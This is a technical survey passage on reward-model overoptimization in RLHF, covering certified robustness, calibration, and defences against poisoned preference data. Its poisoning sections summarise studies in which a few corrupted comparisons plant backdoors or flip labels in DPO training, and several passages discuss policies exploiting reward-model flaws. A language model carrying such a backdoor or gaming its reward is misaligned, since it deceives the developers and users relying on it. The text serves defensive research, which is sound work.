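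The reference policy's contribution can be much larger than the reward model's. Suppose the reference policy refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time under one wording and 10% of the time under another. Its odds of refusing fall from 999:1 to 1:9, a factor of about 9,000. If the reward model gives the same scores under both wordings (d = 0), the ideal policy's odds fall by the same factor. With a reward gap of 1 in favour of refusing and β = 0.1, the ideal policy would still refuse more than 99.9% of the time under both wordings, but a robustness certificate doesn't cover the size of that gap.

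The bound also doesn't automatically apply to a policy trained with PPO. The ideal policy is defined separately for every prompt, whereas PPO only scores responses to the prompts it trains on. If x′ isn't one of them, the policy's behaviour on x′ depends on how the network generalizes, not on the reward model's scores for x′. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it scores responses to each prompt when the user submits it.

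### Where the number d comes from

For a linear reward layer on a frozen language model, rewording the input changes the score by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance the representation moves. That distance is hard to bound for every possible rewording. The usual method multiplies together the largest stretch each layer can cause, and the product grows quickly. If 24 layers can each stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 17,000, even if real rewordings never stretch it nearly that much.

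Randomized smoothing doesn't require analysing the network. In its original form, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to a classifier's input and returns the most common prediction. With two classes, if the returned class has probability p under the noise, moving the input by less than s·Φ⁻¹(p) can't change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that radius is 1.16. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version that masks random words, replaces them with words of similar meaning and takes the most common prediction.

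Smoothing suits decisions better than scores, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a smoothed reward model keeps each word of the prompt with probability q, masks the rest and averages its score over all random maskings. If a rewording substitutes m words, the two versions are identical whenever all m words are masked, which happens with probability (1 − q)^m. With scores in a range of width R, the two averages can therefore differ by at most

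R·(1 − (1 − q)^m).

To guarantee d = 0.1 for a single substituted word when R = 10, q must be 1%, so the reward model would receive only one word in a hundred. It is easier to guarantee which of two responses wins. If A wins under 90% of maskings and q is 30%, one substitution can lower that share to 60% at worst, so A still wins. Best-of-N with N = 2 depends only on which response wins, but the KL-regularized policy also depends on the size of the reward gap.

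The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the requirement at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. A training run that scores 500,000 responses would therefore need at least 5 billion reward evaluations.

### Robust to what, and where

The value of d means little until we compare it with the gaps in score between good and bad responses. A reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly robust, with d = 0 for any rewording, but its ideal optimized policy is the reference policy. Dividing every score by 10 also makes d ten times smaller without improving anything. To get the same policy from the smaller scores, the developer has to divide β by 10 as well, which leaves 2d/β unchanged.

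The second limit is that each smoothing certificate usually holds only in a small ball around one test example. For 50-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a ball that allows changes to any three tokens contains about 4 × 10^19 responses. A million such balls contain at most 4 × 10^25 of the roughly 10^255 possible responses. Most of the rest are gibberish, but a policy trained for high scores can still produce responses outside these balls. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, or chance level, as ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point.

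### Certifying the direction of an update

Ono and colleagues apply the certified radius to the reward model's parameters and compute it during training on the policy's current responses. Using current responses deals with the problem of distant test examples. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), modifies Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

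The advantage A_j of response j is its score minus the group's average. On its own, a response's term in the update makes that response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If an error in the reward model flips the sign, training reinforces a response it should suppress, or the reverse.

The reward model computes its score as r̂ = w·h + b, where h is the representation of the response in the last hidden layer. If the last layer's weights change from w to w + u, the advantage changes by u·(h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average representation. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that is at most ‖u‖·‖h_j − h̄‖. So the sign can't flip as long as ‖u‖ is smaller than

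Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The certified radius is Δ_j. The smoothing formula gives exactly the same value. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to w, and the sign stays the same with probability p, then s·Φ⁻¹(p) = Δ_j. We don't need to sample to find p because the last layer is linear.

SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by the weight 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is now the size of the weight change to guard against. The result is the worst advantage the response could have after a change of that size. In the following constructed group of four responses, ε = 0.2:

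| Response | Score | Advantage | Distance from average representation | Radius Δ | Weight | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.2 |

Response 1 has the highest score but an unusual representation, so a small change to the last layer would put it below average. The method's weights can go negative, so the update now makes response 1 less likely and response 3 more likely. This helps if response 1 exploits a flaw in the reward model, but is harmful if response 1 is the best answer.

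The radius has no natural scale, since doubling w doubles every radius. The method therefore sets ε to a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch. With a quantile of 0.4, 40% of the responses get a negative weight.

### Does it produce a better policy?

Ono and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. As in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the training comparisons. The policy trained on a smaller reward model's scores, and the gold model then compared the policy's responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates for this method and for the best of three other defences against overoptimization.

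| Task and policy | Before optimization | Dr.GRPO | Best other defence | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

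Most of the rise from 21.0% to 60.0% comes from avoiding a late collapse. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8% during training before deteriorating, so stopping it at the right moment would have recovered much of the difference. The gap was also large with a judge from an unrelated model family (13.3% against 43.7%). Weighting responses by the size of their advantage, without the distance term, gave 54.3%. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses gave 57.6% in a single run, and 62.3% in combination with SignCert-PO.

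The gain also depends heavily on the quantile. For Pythia 1B, a quantile of 0.1 gave 20.3%, no better than the baseline, while 0.4 gave the 60.0% in the table. The researchers chose the quantile, like the other methods' settings, using the gold model's judgments on the evaluation prompts. Developers have no gold model, so they could not choose the quantile this way.

On TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, no quantile helped. Raising the quantile from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the reward model's average accuracy on the policy's responses from 67.1% to 71.7%, but the win rate fell from 66.0% to 53.6%. Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate can evidently keep it away from better responses. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed for Pythia 1B with or without SignCert-PO, so the method doesn't replace the KL penalty.

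The certificate guarantees only the sign of an advantage, for one group of responses, under changes to the last layer. A smaller change may flip the sign if it affects the whole network, because (to first order) the radius for the last layer is never smaller than the radius for all parameters. The most important limitation is that a robust sign can still be wrong. If the reward model has learned to give high rewards to invented citations, responses full of them may have very large radii. Ono and colleagues found that signs with larger radii agreed with the gold model more often, but this is an empirical result that the proof doesn't guarantee.

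There is also no theorem about the finished policy, but a parameter certificate can limit how much the ideal policy changes. If the last layer's weights change by at most t, the reward gap between responses A and B changes by at most t·‖h_A − h_B‖, and the ideal policy's log-odds change by at most that amount divided by β. With t = 0.01, ‖h_A − h_B‖ = 10 and β = 0.05, the odds change by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. A developer who rounds the last layer's weights to save memory could use this bound.

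### Poisoned records and private reward training

An attacker who can submit comparisons may try to train unwanted behaviour into the policy. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attackers who write new comparisons to make training produce a policy they have chosen. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which poisoning only 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, and others in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

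Differential privacy limits such attacks because it limits the effect of any few records, whoever wrote them. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved this for private learners in general, and post-processing extends it to the policy. Let H be any measure of harm that is never negative, such as the probability that the finished policy gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt. If reward training is ε-private and no later step reads the records, then for k poisoned records

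E[H with poisoning] ≤ e^(kε)·E[H without poisoning],

where the averages are over the randomness in training. For the proof, write E[H] as the integral of P(H > a) over all a ≥ 0. Each event "H > a" is a statement about the output of a private procedure, so group privacy limits its probability to e^(kε) times the original, and integrating preserves the factor. Like the privacy guarantee itself, the bound doesn't depend on β.

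Suppose that, without an attack, training would produce a policy with an average harm probability of 1 in 10,000. The bound gives the following limits:

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011% | 0.016% | 0.027% |
| 5 | 0.016% | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.027% | 1.5% | No useful limit |
| 50 | 1.5% | No useful limit | No useful limit |

A nonzero δ adds a small term, which is 0.09 percentage points for five records at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5.

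The bound is most useful for backdoors. A developer can test the policy directly for ordinary harms, but not for a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows. The bound covers that phrase too, if we assume that a policy trained on clean data would rarely misbehave when the phrase appears in a prompt.

The bound stops being informative at fewer poisoned records than a realistic attack would use. At ε = 0.5, the strictest setting in Cho and Sun's experiment with 32,000 comparisons, the bound on the probability of a harm that would otherwise occur 1 time in 10,000 exceeds 100% at 19 poisoned records, about 0.06% of the data. Keeping it below 100% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 160 records, would require ε below 0.06. An attack may still fail when the bound exceeds 100%, and private learners in the experiments of Ma and colleagues resisted poisoning better than the theory predicts, but that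 protection is observed, not guaranteed.

Policy-level certificates have done better outside language models. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) trained game-playing policies privately on recorded play and used the same argument in reverse to bound how far the expected score can fall. In the Atari game Freeway, they certified that the expected score would drop by less than half even if an attacker poisoned 7.17% of the recorded games, about 70 out of 976. Measuring privacy loss with Rényi divergence gave tighter bounds than ε and δ in all their settings. The noise added for privacy lowered one algorithm's average score from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9.

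### Flipped labels in DPO

With DPO, a certificate against poisoning has to cover policy training itself. Most of the robust versions of DPO don't attempt this. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes them as either assuming a particular noise model or training for the worst case among distributions close to the data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who flips up to K labels of their choice.

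The proof is for log-linear policies, whose response probabilities are proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x,y)) for a fixed feature vector ψ. Let v be the difference between the features of the winning and losing responses in a record. The record's gradient is β(σ(z) − 1)v, where z is the margin by which the policy favours the winner. Flipping the label reverses the signs of z and v, so the gradient becomes βσ(z)v. The flip therefore changes the gradient by βv, whatever the current weights are. A developer can use this to calculate before training how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false.

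The defence, Trim-K, deletes the K records with the largest possible impact and trains on the rest. Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data is at most

½·(G/μ)²,

where G bounds the error in the gradient, from both the deleted records and the surviving flips, and μ measures how sharply the training loss curves. The result also requires training to stay within a bounded region.

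This bound applies to the policy itself, but it can be very loose. The paper's main experiment uses 160,000 records and 384 features. If β = 1, every v has length 1 and the features vary in all 384 directions, μ can't exceed ¼ × 1/384, or about 0.00065. With 1% of labels flipped, G is then about 0.03 and the bound on the KL divergence is over 1,000. It drops below 1 only for 49 flips or fewer.

The measured effects were far smaller. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels as a stress test. When the flips hit the highest-impact records, trimming reduced the divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018. Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a specific target policy, where adding it to an L2 penalty reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. The defence also needs a correct upper limit, K, on the number of flips. The guarantee doesn't hold if K is too low, and the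 developer discards good data if it's too high.

### Certificates for one prediction at a time

Another family of defences certifies individual outputs instead of bounding the whole policy. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divide the preference records into separate shards, train a policy on each with DPO, and let the policies vote on every token. A poisoned record affects only one shard, so k poisoned records can change at most k votes. If the leading token is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes, k poisoned records cannot change which token wins.

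Suppose 20 policies cast 12 votes for one token, 6 for another and 2 for a token that begins a harmful answer. The leading token is 6 votes ahead, so the output is certified not to change if two records are poisoned. To force the harmful token, the attacker has to change at least five votes. Ghitu and Wicker call the guarantee against any change stability and the guarantee against harmful tokens validity, and give an algorithm for computing validity. Validity is often the one that matters, since replacing "You should" with "To" at the start of an answer does no harm.

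The experiments used HH-RLHF with 20 shards and models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. For OLMo-1B, the first token was certified as stable on 94.6% of prompts against one poisoned record and on 45.5% against nine. The certified part of a response, counted from its start, averaged 6.1 tokens against one record and 0.5 tokens against nine. A more elaborate voting rule raised these averages to 8.1 and 0.8. Validity certificates covered more tokens, about 21 tokens against one record and 9 tokens against nine.

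As with differential privacy, the defense performed better in tests than the proofs guaranteed. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the data, enough to reach every shard, the certificates no longer applied, but voting still cut one attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. More shards give stronger certificates but make the system slower. In a separate experiment on choosing software tools, 500 shards gave a median certificate against 249 poisoned records, or 0.5% of the data, but a response took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3 seconds.

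A developer could use the same voting scheme for reward models, with each shard's model voting on which of two responses is better. Whether the certificates carry through to a policy depends on how many votes its training uses. If every comparison in the run is certified against k poisoned records, and the prompts and random seeds are fixed, poisoning up to k records doesn't change the first update. The policy then writes the same responses, so the second update is also unchanged. The same holds for every later update, so the finished policy is identical.

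After one uncertified comparison, the two runs may produce different responses, so certificates computed in one run no longer apply to the other. The Pythia 1B runs of Ono and colleagues took 2,000 steps with 256 responses each, or 512,000 responses in total. If training used one comparison per response and 99.99% of the comparisons were certified, about 51 would remain uncertified. Best-of-N needs only N − 1 comparisons to pick a response. With N = 16 and the same certification rate, the chance that all 15 are certified would be about 99.85% if failures were independent.

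## Calibration: exact calibration survives ideal optimization, approximate calibration may not

Calibration requires only that a reward model's errors cancel out among responses with the same score, so a calibrated model can still score every response wrongly. This condition is much weaker than a uniform error bound, but it rules out overoptimization in the ideal optimized policy, because that policy treats all responses with the same score alike. The proof requires calibration to be exact and to hold for each prompt separately, and it doesn't cover a trained network that shifts probability between responses with equal scores.

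### What has to match what

The calibration described in the first section is about preference probabilities. Responses that the model gives a 73% chance of winning a comparison should win 73% of the time.

Calibration of scores concerns rewards. Scores are calibrated if, for every v, the responses scored v have an average true reward of v:

E[r(x,y) | r̂(x,y) = v] = v.

If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, calibration requires 80% of the answers scored 0.8 to be correct. *Pooled* calibration averages over responses to different prompts. *Per-prompt* calibration requires the same equation to hold for each prompt separately. *Multicalibration* lies between the two and requires it to hold within each of a chosen set of groups, such as mathematics prompts or long responses.

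Calibrated preference probabilities don't guarantee calibrated scores. Suppose a reward model gives the same score gap to two equally common kinds of pairs. In one kind the better response wins 99% of the time (a true gap of 4.60), and in the other it wins 50% (a true gap of 0). The calibrated win probability is 74.5%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.07, but the true gaps average 2.30.

Calibrated pairwise probabilities also don't determine which of several responses is best. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give an example in which all six rankings of three responses are equally likely. The model gives probability 1/3 to the order 1-2-3, 1/3 to 3-2-1 and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is then 1/2, which is correct, but the model's implied probability that response 2 is best is 1/6 when it should be 1/3. They also prove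 that in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, pairwise probabilities can be calibrated while the probabilities of full rankings are wrong.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in a different sense. A response's "calibrated reward" is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower than it does, with ties counting half. Computing this rank requires no true rewards, so a developer can do it with any reward model, however wrong.

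All of these are properties of the reward model. They are separate from the calibration of the policy's own confidence, which requires, for example, that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### Why selecting by score preserves calibration

Suppose the scores are calibrated for every prompt under the reference policy. Take any policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight that depends only on the prompt and the score:

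π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·w(x, r̂(x,y)).

All responses to x with score v have the same weight, w(x,v). Summing over those responses,

E_π[r | r̂ = v, x] = Σ π_ref(y|x)·w(x,v)·r(x,y) / Σ π_ref(y|x)·w(x,v) = E_ref[r | r̂ = v, x] = v,

because w(x,v) cancels. The scores are therefore still calibrated under the new policy, and averaging over all scores gives E_π[r] = E_π[r̂].

The ideal optimized policy weights each of the reference policy's responses by exp(v/β)/Z(x), which for a given prompt depends only on the response's score v. The same is true of best-of-N with random tie-breaking, because the winner is a random draw from the reference policy's responses with the winning score. It is also true of the chi-squared policy that Huang and colleagues use for pessimism.

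The average learned reward of such a policy is thus exactly its average true reward. Lowering β never lowers the ideal optimized policy's average learned reward, so it can't lower the average true reward either, and overoptimization can't happen. This holds however large the individual errors are. In a constructed example, 10% of the reference policy's responses have a learned reward of 5, and half of those have a true reward of 10 and half have a true reward of 0. The other 90% have learned and true rewards of 0. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives responses with a learned reward of 5 with probability 94%, and its learned and true rewards both average 4.71. The average size of the error is also 4.71, so a bound on the average error alone couldn't rule out an average true reward of zero.

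*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that calibrated predictions give to anyone who acts on them, "no surprises" and "no regrets". The counterpart of "no surprises" here is that the policy earns the reward its scores predict. The counterpart of "no regrets" is that the policy has the highest true J of all policies that weight responses only by prompt and score, because each of those policies has the same J whether it is computed with r or r̂.

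Exact calibration guarantees that the learned reward still matches the true reward on average after ideal optimization, but it doesn't limit how far the optimized policy falls short of the best one. In the example, the ideal optimized policy has a J of 2.76, while a policy that could distinguish the responses worth 10 from those worth 0 would reach 7.01. In the extreme case, a reward model that gives every response the prompt's average true reward is perfectly calibrated but provides no signal for improving the policy.

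Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't identify a constant added to all their scores, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that constant. If responses to prompt x that score v have an average true value of v + c(x), the same proof applies, and the policy's gain over the reference policy is still exactly what the scores predict.

### The optimizer's curse

Overoptimization resembles a problem that decision analysts have long known. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment.

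These estimates are unbiased, meaning that the estimates for an option with true value r average r. Calibration reverses the condition and requires that the true values of options with estimate v average v. In the illustration, a calibrated estimator would give every option a value of zero, so there would be no disappointment.

In a constructed example, the true rewards of a prompt's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true reward plus independent noise with the same distribution. Responses with score v then have an average true reward of v/2. Best-of-16 selects a response with an average score of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. Halving every score calibrates them, which is the kind of Bayesian adjustment Smith and Winkler recommend. Best-of-16 still selects the same response, but its average score is now 1.25, equal to its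 average true reward.

With a KL penalty, halving the scores changes the policy too. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy for the raw scores has an average true reward of 2 and a KL divergence of 4, so its true J is 2 − 0.5·4 = 0, no better than the reference policy's. With the calibrated scores, the true reward and the KL divergence are both 1, so J is 0.5. The raw scores give a J of zero at every β because the policy moves twice as far as the evidence justifies, and the penalty cancels the whole gain in true reward.

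### Two prompts that share a score

Developers can rarely check calibration separately for each prompt, because that would take many labelled responses per prompt. They usually pool responses across prompts, and the proof then fails because the weight w(x,v) differs between prompts and no longer cancels.

Consider two equally common prompts, one hard and one easy. The reference policy reaches a score of 1 with probability 0.1 on the hard prompt and 0.9 on the easy one. Responses scored 1 have a true reward of 0.1 on the hard prompt and 1.1 on the easy one. All other responses have a score and a true reward of 0. Pooled calibration is exact, since responses scored 1 are worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1 on average. Optimization changes this:

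| Policy | Chance of score 1, hard prompt | Chance of score 1, easy prompt | Average true reward of responses scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 99.99% | 0.84 |
| Best-of-16 | 81% | Almost 100% | 0.65 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.5 | 45% | 98.5% | 0.79 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.1 | 99.96% | Almost 100% | 0.60 |

Best-of-16 makes high-scoring responses eight times as common on the hard prompt but only 1.1 times as common on the easy one, where they were already common, so the overrated responses gain weight relative to the underrated ones. True reward still rises here, from 0.5 to 0.59, while the learned reward rises from 0.5 to 0.91. But if responses scored 1 have a true reward of −0.9 on the hard prompt and 1.21 on the easy one, pooled calibration still holds and best-of-16 lowers the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.24.

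This pattern seems likely in practice. A reward model that underestimates how much prompts differ in difficulty will overrate answers to hard prompts and underrate answers to easy ones, and optimization has the most room to raise the score on hard prompts.

### Errors in the rare high scores

Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). Responses are sorted into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between mean score and mean true reward in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of responses. These shares depend on the distribution the responses are sampled from. If the top bin holds 1% of the reference policy's responses and its scores are too high by 1, that bin adds 0.01 to the ECE. Best-of-100 returns a response from that bin 63% of the time, so the bin adds 0.63 to the ECE on best-of-100 responses. This is the same magnification by the density ratio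 that undermines bounds on the average error, except that errors that cancel out within a score level don't count.

Such an error is hard to notice because a test with 1,000 labelled responses would have only about ten in that bin. If ten answers score around 0.9 and nine are correct, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 55% to almost 100%. A developer would do better to sample many responses and label those with high scores.

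Gopalan and colleagues point out that no finite sample can establish a small ECE for scores that vary continuously, because almost every exact score occurs only once. Testers avoid this problem by grouping scores into bins, but a certificate for bins covers only a policy that treats all scores within a bin alike. At β = 0.01, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a response scored 1.0 over one scored 0.9 by 22,026, even if both fall in the same certified bin. Rounding every score to its bin's average before optimization restores the guarantee but discards any useful differences within the bin.

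### Responses with equal scores

The ideal policy preserves the reference policy's proportions among equally scored responses, but a trained network may not. Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses to a prompt scored 0.5, half are short and correct and half are long and wrong. Training on other prompts may make long responses more common everywhere, until the policy gives nine long ones for every short one. Their average learned reward is still 0.5, but their average true reward has fallen to 0.1. The KL divergence of this shift is 0.37, so at β = 0.01 it lowers J by less than 0.004. A policy can therefore be almost optimal under the training objective and still lose most of the true reward among responses with the same score.

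Without any penalty, the objective doesn't determine these proportions. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every way of dividing the probability among correct responses earns the same reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that any optimal policy for this reward gives a single correct response with probability 1, but only some optimal policies do. Which one a network reaches depends on its starting point and the details of training.

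### A judge that stayed calibrated

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) is the most direct test so far. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a 26-billion-parameter model to judge whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. To remove position bias, they asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They then fitted two calibration parameters to 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models, and froze the judge. Using the judge's output as the reward, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps and logged whether each of the 25,600 sampled answers was actually correct.

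The judge's ECE on those answers was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same model and calibration procedure but took the model's ordinary next-token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141. The first judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training, so it showed no sign of overoptimization. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the reference answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%.

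A further run, on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, went less well:

| | All 5,584 training problems | The 1,758 hard problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | +0.11 |
| ECE on the policy's own answers | 0.074 | 0.11 |
| MATH500 accuracy with the judge's reward | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| MATH500 accuracy with the reference answers | 76.9% | 75.3% |

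On the hard problems, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. So a judge that was slightly too cautious on the whole set was too generous on the hard part of it, much as in the example with two prompts. (The reward in this run also included partial credit for correct steps, and training lasted only 50 steps. The gap in accuracy between the last two rows was not statistically significant.)

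The result on the full set is encouraging, but the experiment optimized only mildly against the judge. It used one random seed, one small policy with a much larger judge, and only mathematics. At the β of 0.001 that Agnihotri and Kapoor used, the ideal policy would give almost only top-scoring answers, and 100 training steps leave a policy far from that ideal. They also found, without training a policy, that the same calibration transferred poorly to code. Among programming answers that scored above 0.9 before calibration, only 74% were correct, compared with 87% in mathematics. Optimization would push a policy towards those high scores. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled programming answers reduced the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

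### Most reward models start out miscalibrated

Ordinary reward models are often much further from calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied σ to the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used 8-billion-parameter reward model, to turn them into probabilities. The average probability was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. When they used 100 labels to fix the scale, the ECE fell from 0.455 to 0.073.

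Different training can also improve calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that an untrained Qwen-2.5-32B judge had an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The paper's own best model of the same size had an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%. Thies and colleagues likewise found that better-calibrated reward models tend to be more accurate on the successor benchmark, RewardBench 2. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They leave open how miscalibration affects a policy trained on the scores.

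An uninformative judge can have an ECE of zero, so Agnihotri and Kapoor rely mainly on the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, and it also penalizes uninformative predictions.

The errors also depend on which model wrote the response. Process reward models estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that the ones it tested consistently overestimated this chance, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. After recalibration, the errors averaged roughly zero. But the true chance of success depends on the policy that finishes the solution, so training the policy changes the probability that the scores are supposed to match.

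*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data doesn't solve the general problem. With unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, reward training finds the parameters that fit those responses best. If the model can't represent the true reward exactly, different parameters generally fit the policy's responses best after its first update. The estimate is then *inconsistent*, meaning that collecting more of the original data doesn't make it converge to the best parameters for the current policy.

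The reason is easiest to see with a linear reward layer, where minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss makes the prediction errors, weighted by each feature difference, average to zero over pairs from the starting policy. The errors need not average to zero at each score, or over pairs from another policy. This doesn't contradict the preservation proof, which assumes per-prompt calibration that a misspecified model usually lacks.

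### Policies become overconfident even with perfect rewards

A calibrated reward model is little evidence that users can trust the policy's own confidence. In the first section's two-response example, the reward model gave A a 73% chance of beating B, but the ideal policy at β = 0.1 produced A 99.995% of the time. Someone who reads the policy's probabilities as confidence would see near certainty, even if the reward model's 73% is perfectly calibrated.

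This happens in experiments with automatically checked answers, where the reward is accurate by construction. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error, measured only in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 0.312 to 0.362. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested several reward schemes on three small models and found that rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident policies.

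Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, studied whether a policy's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math models, accuracy rose while this ranking got worse. To explain this, they rewrite the GRPO update as a sum over pairs of answers. Apart from the KL penalty and rescaling, the update raises the average gap in log-probability per token between correct and wrong answers. This average can be large even when many pairs are in the wrong order. For example, gaps of 10, −1 and −1 average 2.67, but the wrong answer has the higher confidence in two of the three pairs. The proof shows that GRPO doesn't guarantee a better ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking must get worse. Replacing the average gap with a logistic loss, which gives most weight to pairs in the wrong order, improved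 the ranking by up to 15% with similar or better accuracy.

Some rewards do not measurably harm calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. The ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, an increase that was not statistically significant and gives little support to the title's claim of collapse.

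The policy's confidence seems to need its own training signal. Ma, Wen and colleagues had the policy state its confidence after each solution and trained the confidence tokens with a separate reward. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO.

### Multicalibration and decision calibration

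Per-prompt calibration is more than any particular optimizer needs. Let w(x,y) be the density ratio of the trained policy. For each score v,

E_π[(r − r̂)·1(r̂ = v)] = E_ref[w(x,y)·(r − r̂)·1(r̂ = v)],

where 1(r̂ = v) is 1 for responses scored v and 0 for others. Multicalibration makes the right side zero with w replaced by any function h in a chosen class. If the class contains w, the scores therefore stay calibrated under the new policy, even if that policy looks at more than the score.

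Two results make versions of this precise. According to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), a predictor remains multicalibrated after a shift if multiplying any function in the class by the density ratio gives another function in the class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) has a theorem for density ratios that the class only approximates. A short argument shows what approximation costs. If h is in the class and s² is the average squared error under the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

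|E_π[r] − E_π[r̂]| ≤ √(E_ref[(w − h)²])·s.

If the class contains only the constant function h = 1, the root is √χ² and the bound is essentially the earlier one from squared error, which is 2 for s = 0.1 and χ² = 400. If the class contains a function whose root mean squared distance from w is 1, the gap is at most 0.1 for the same s.

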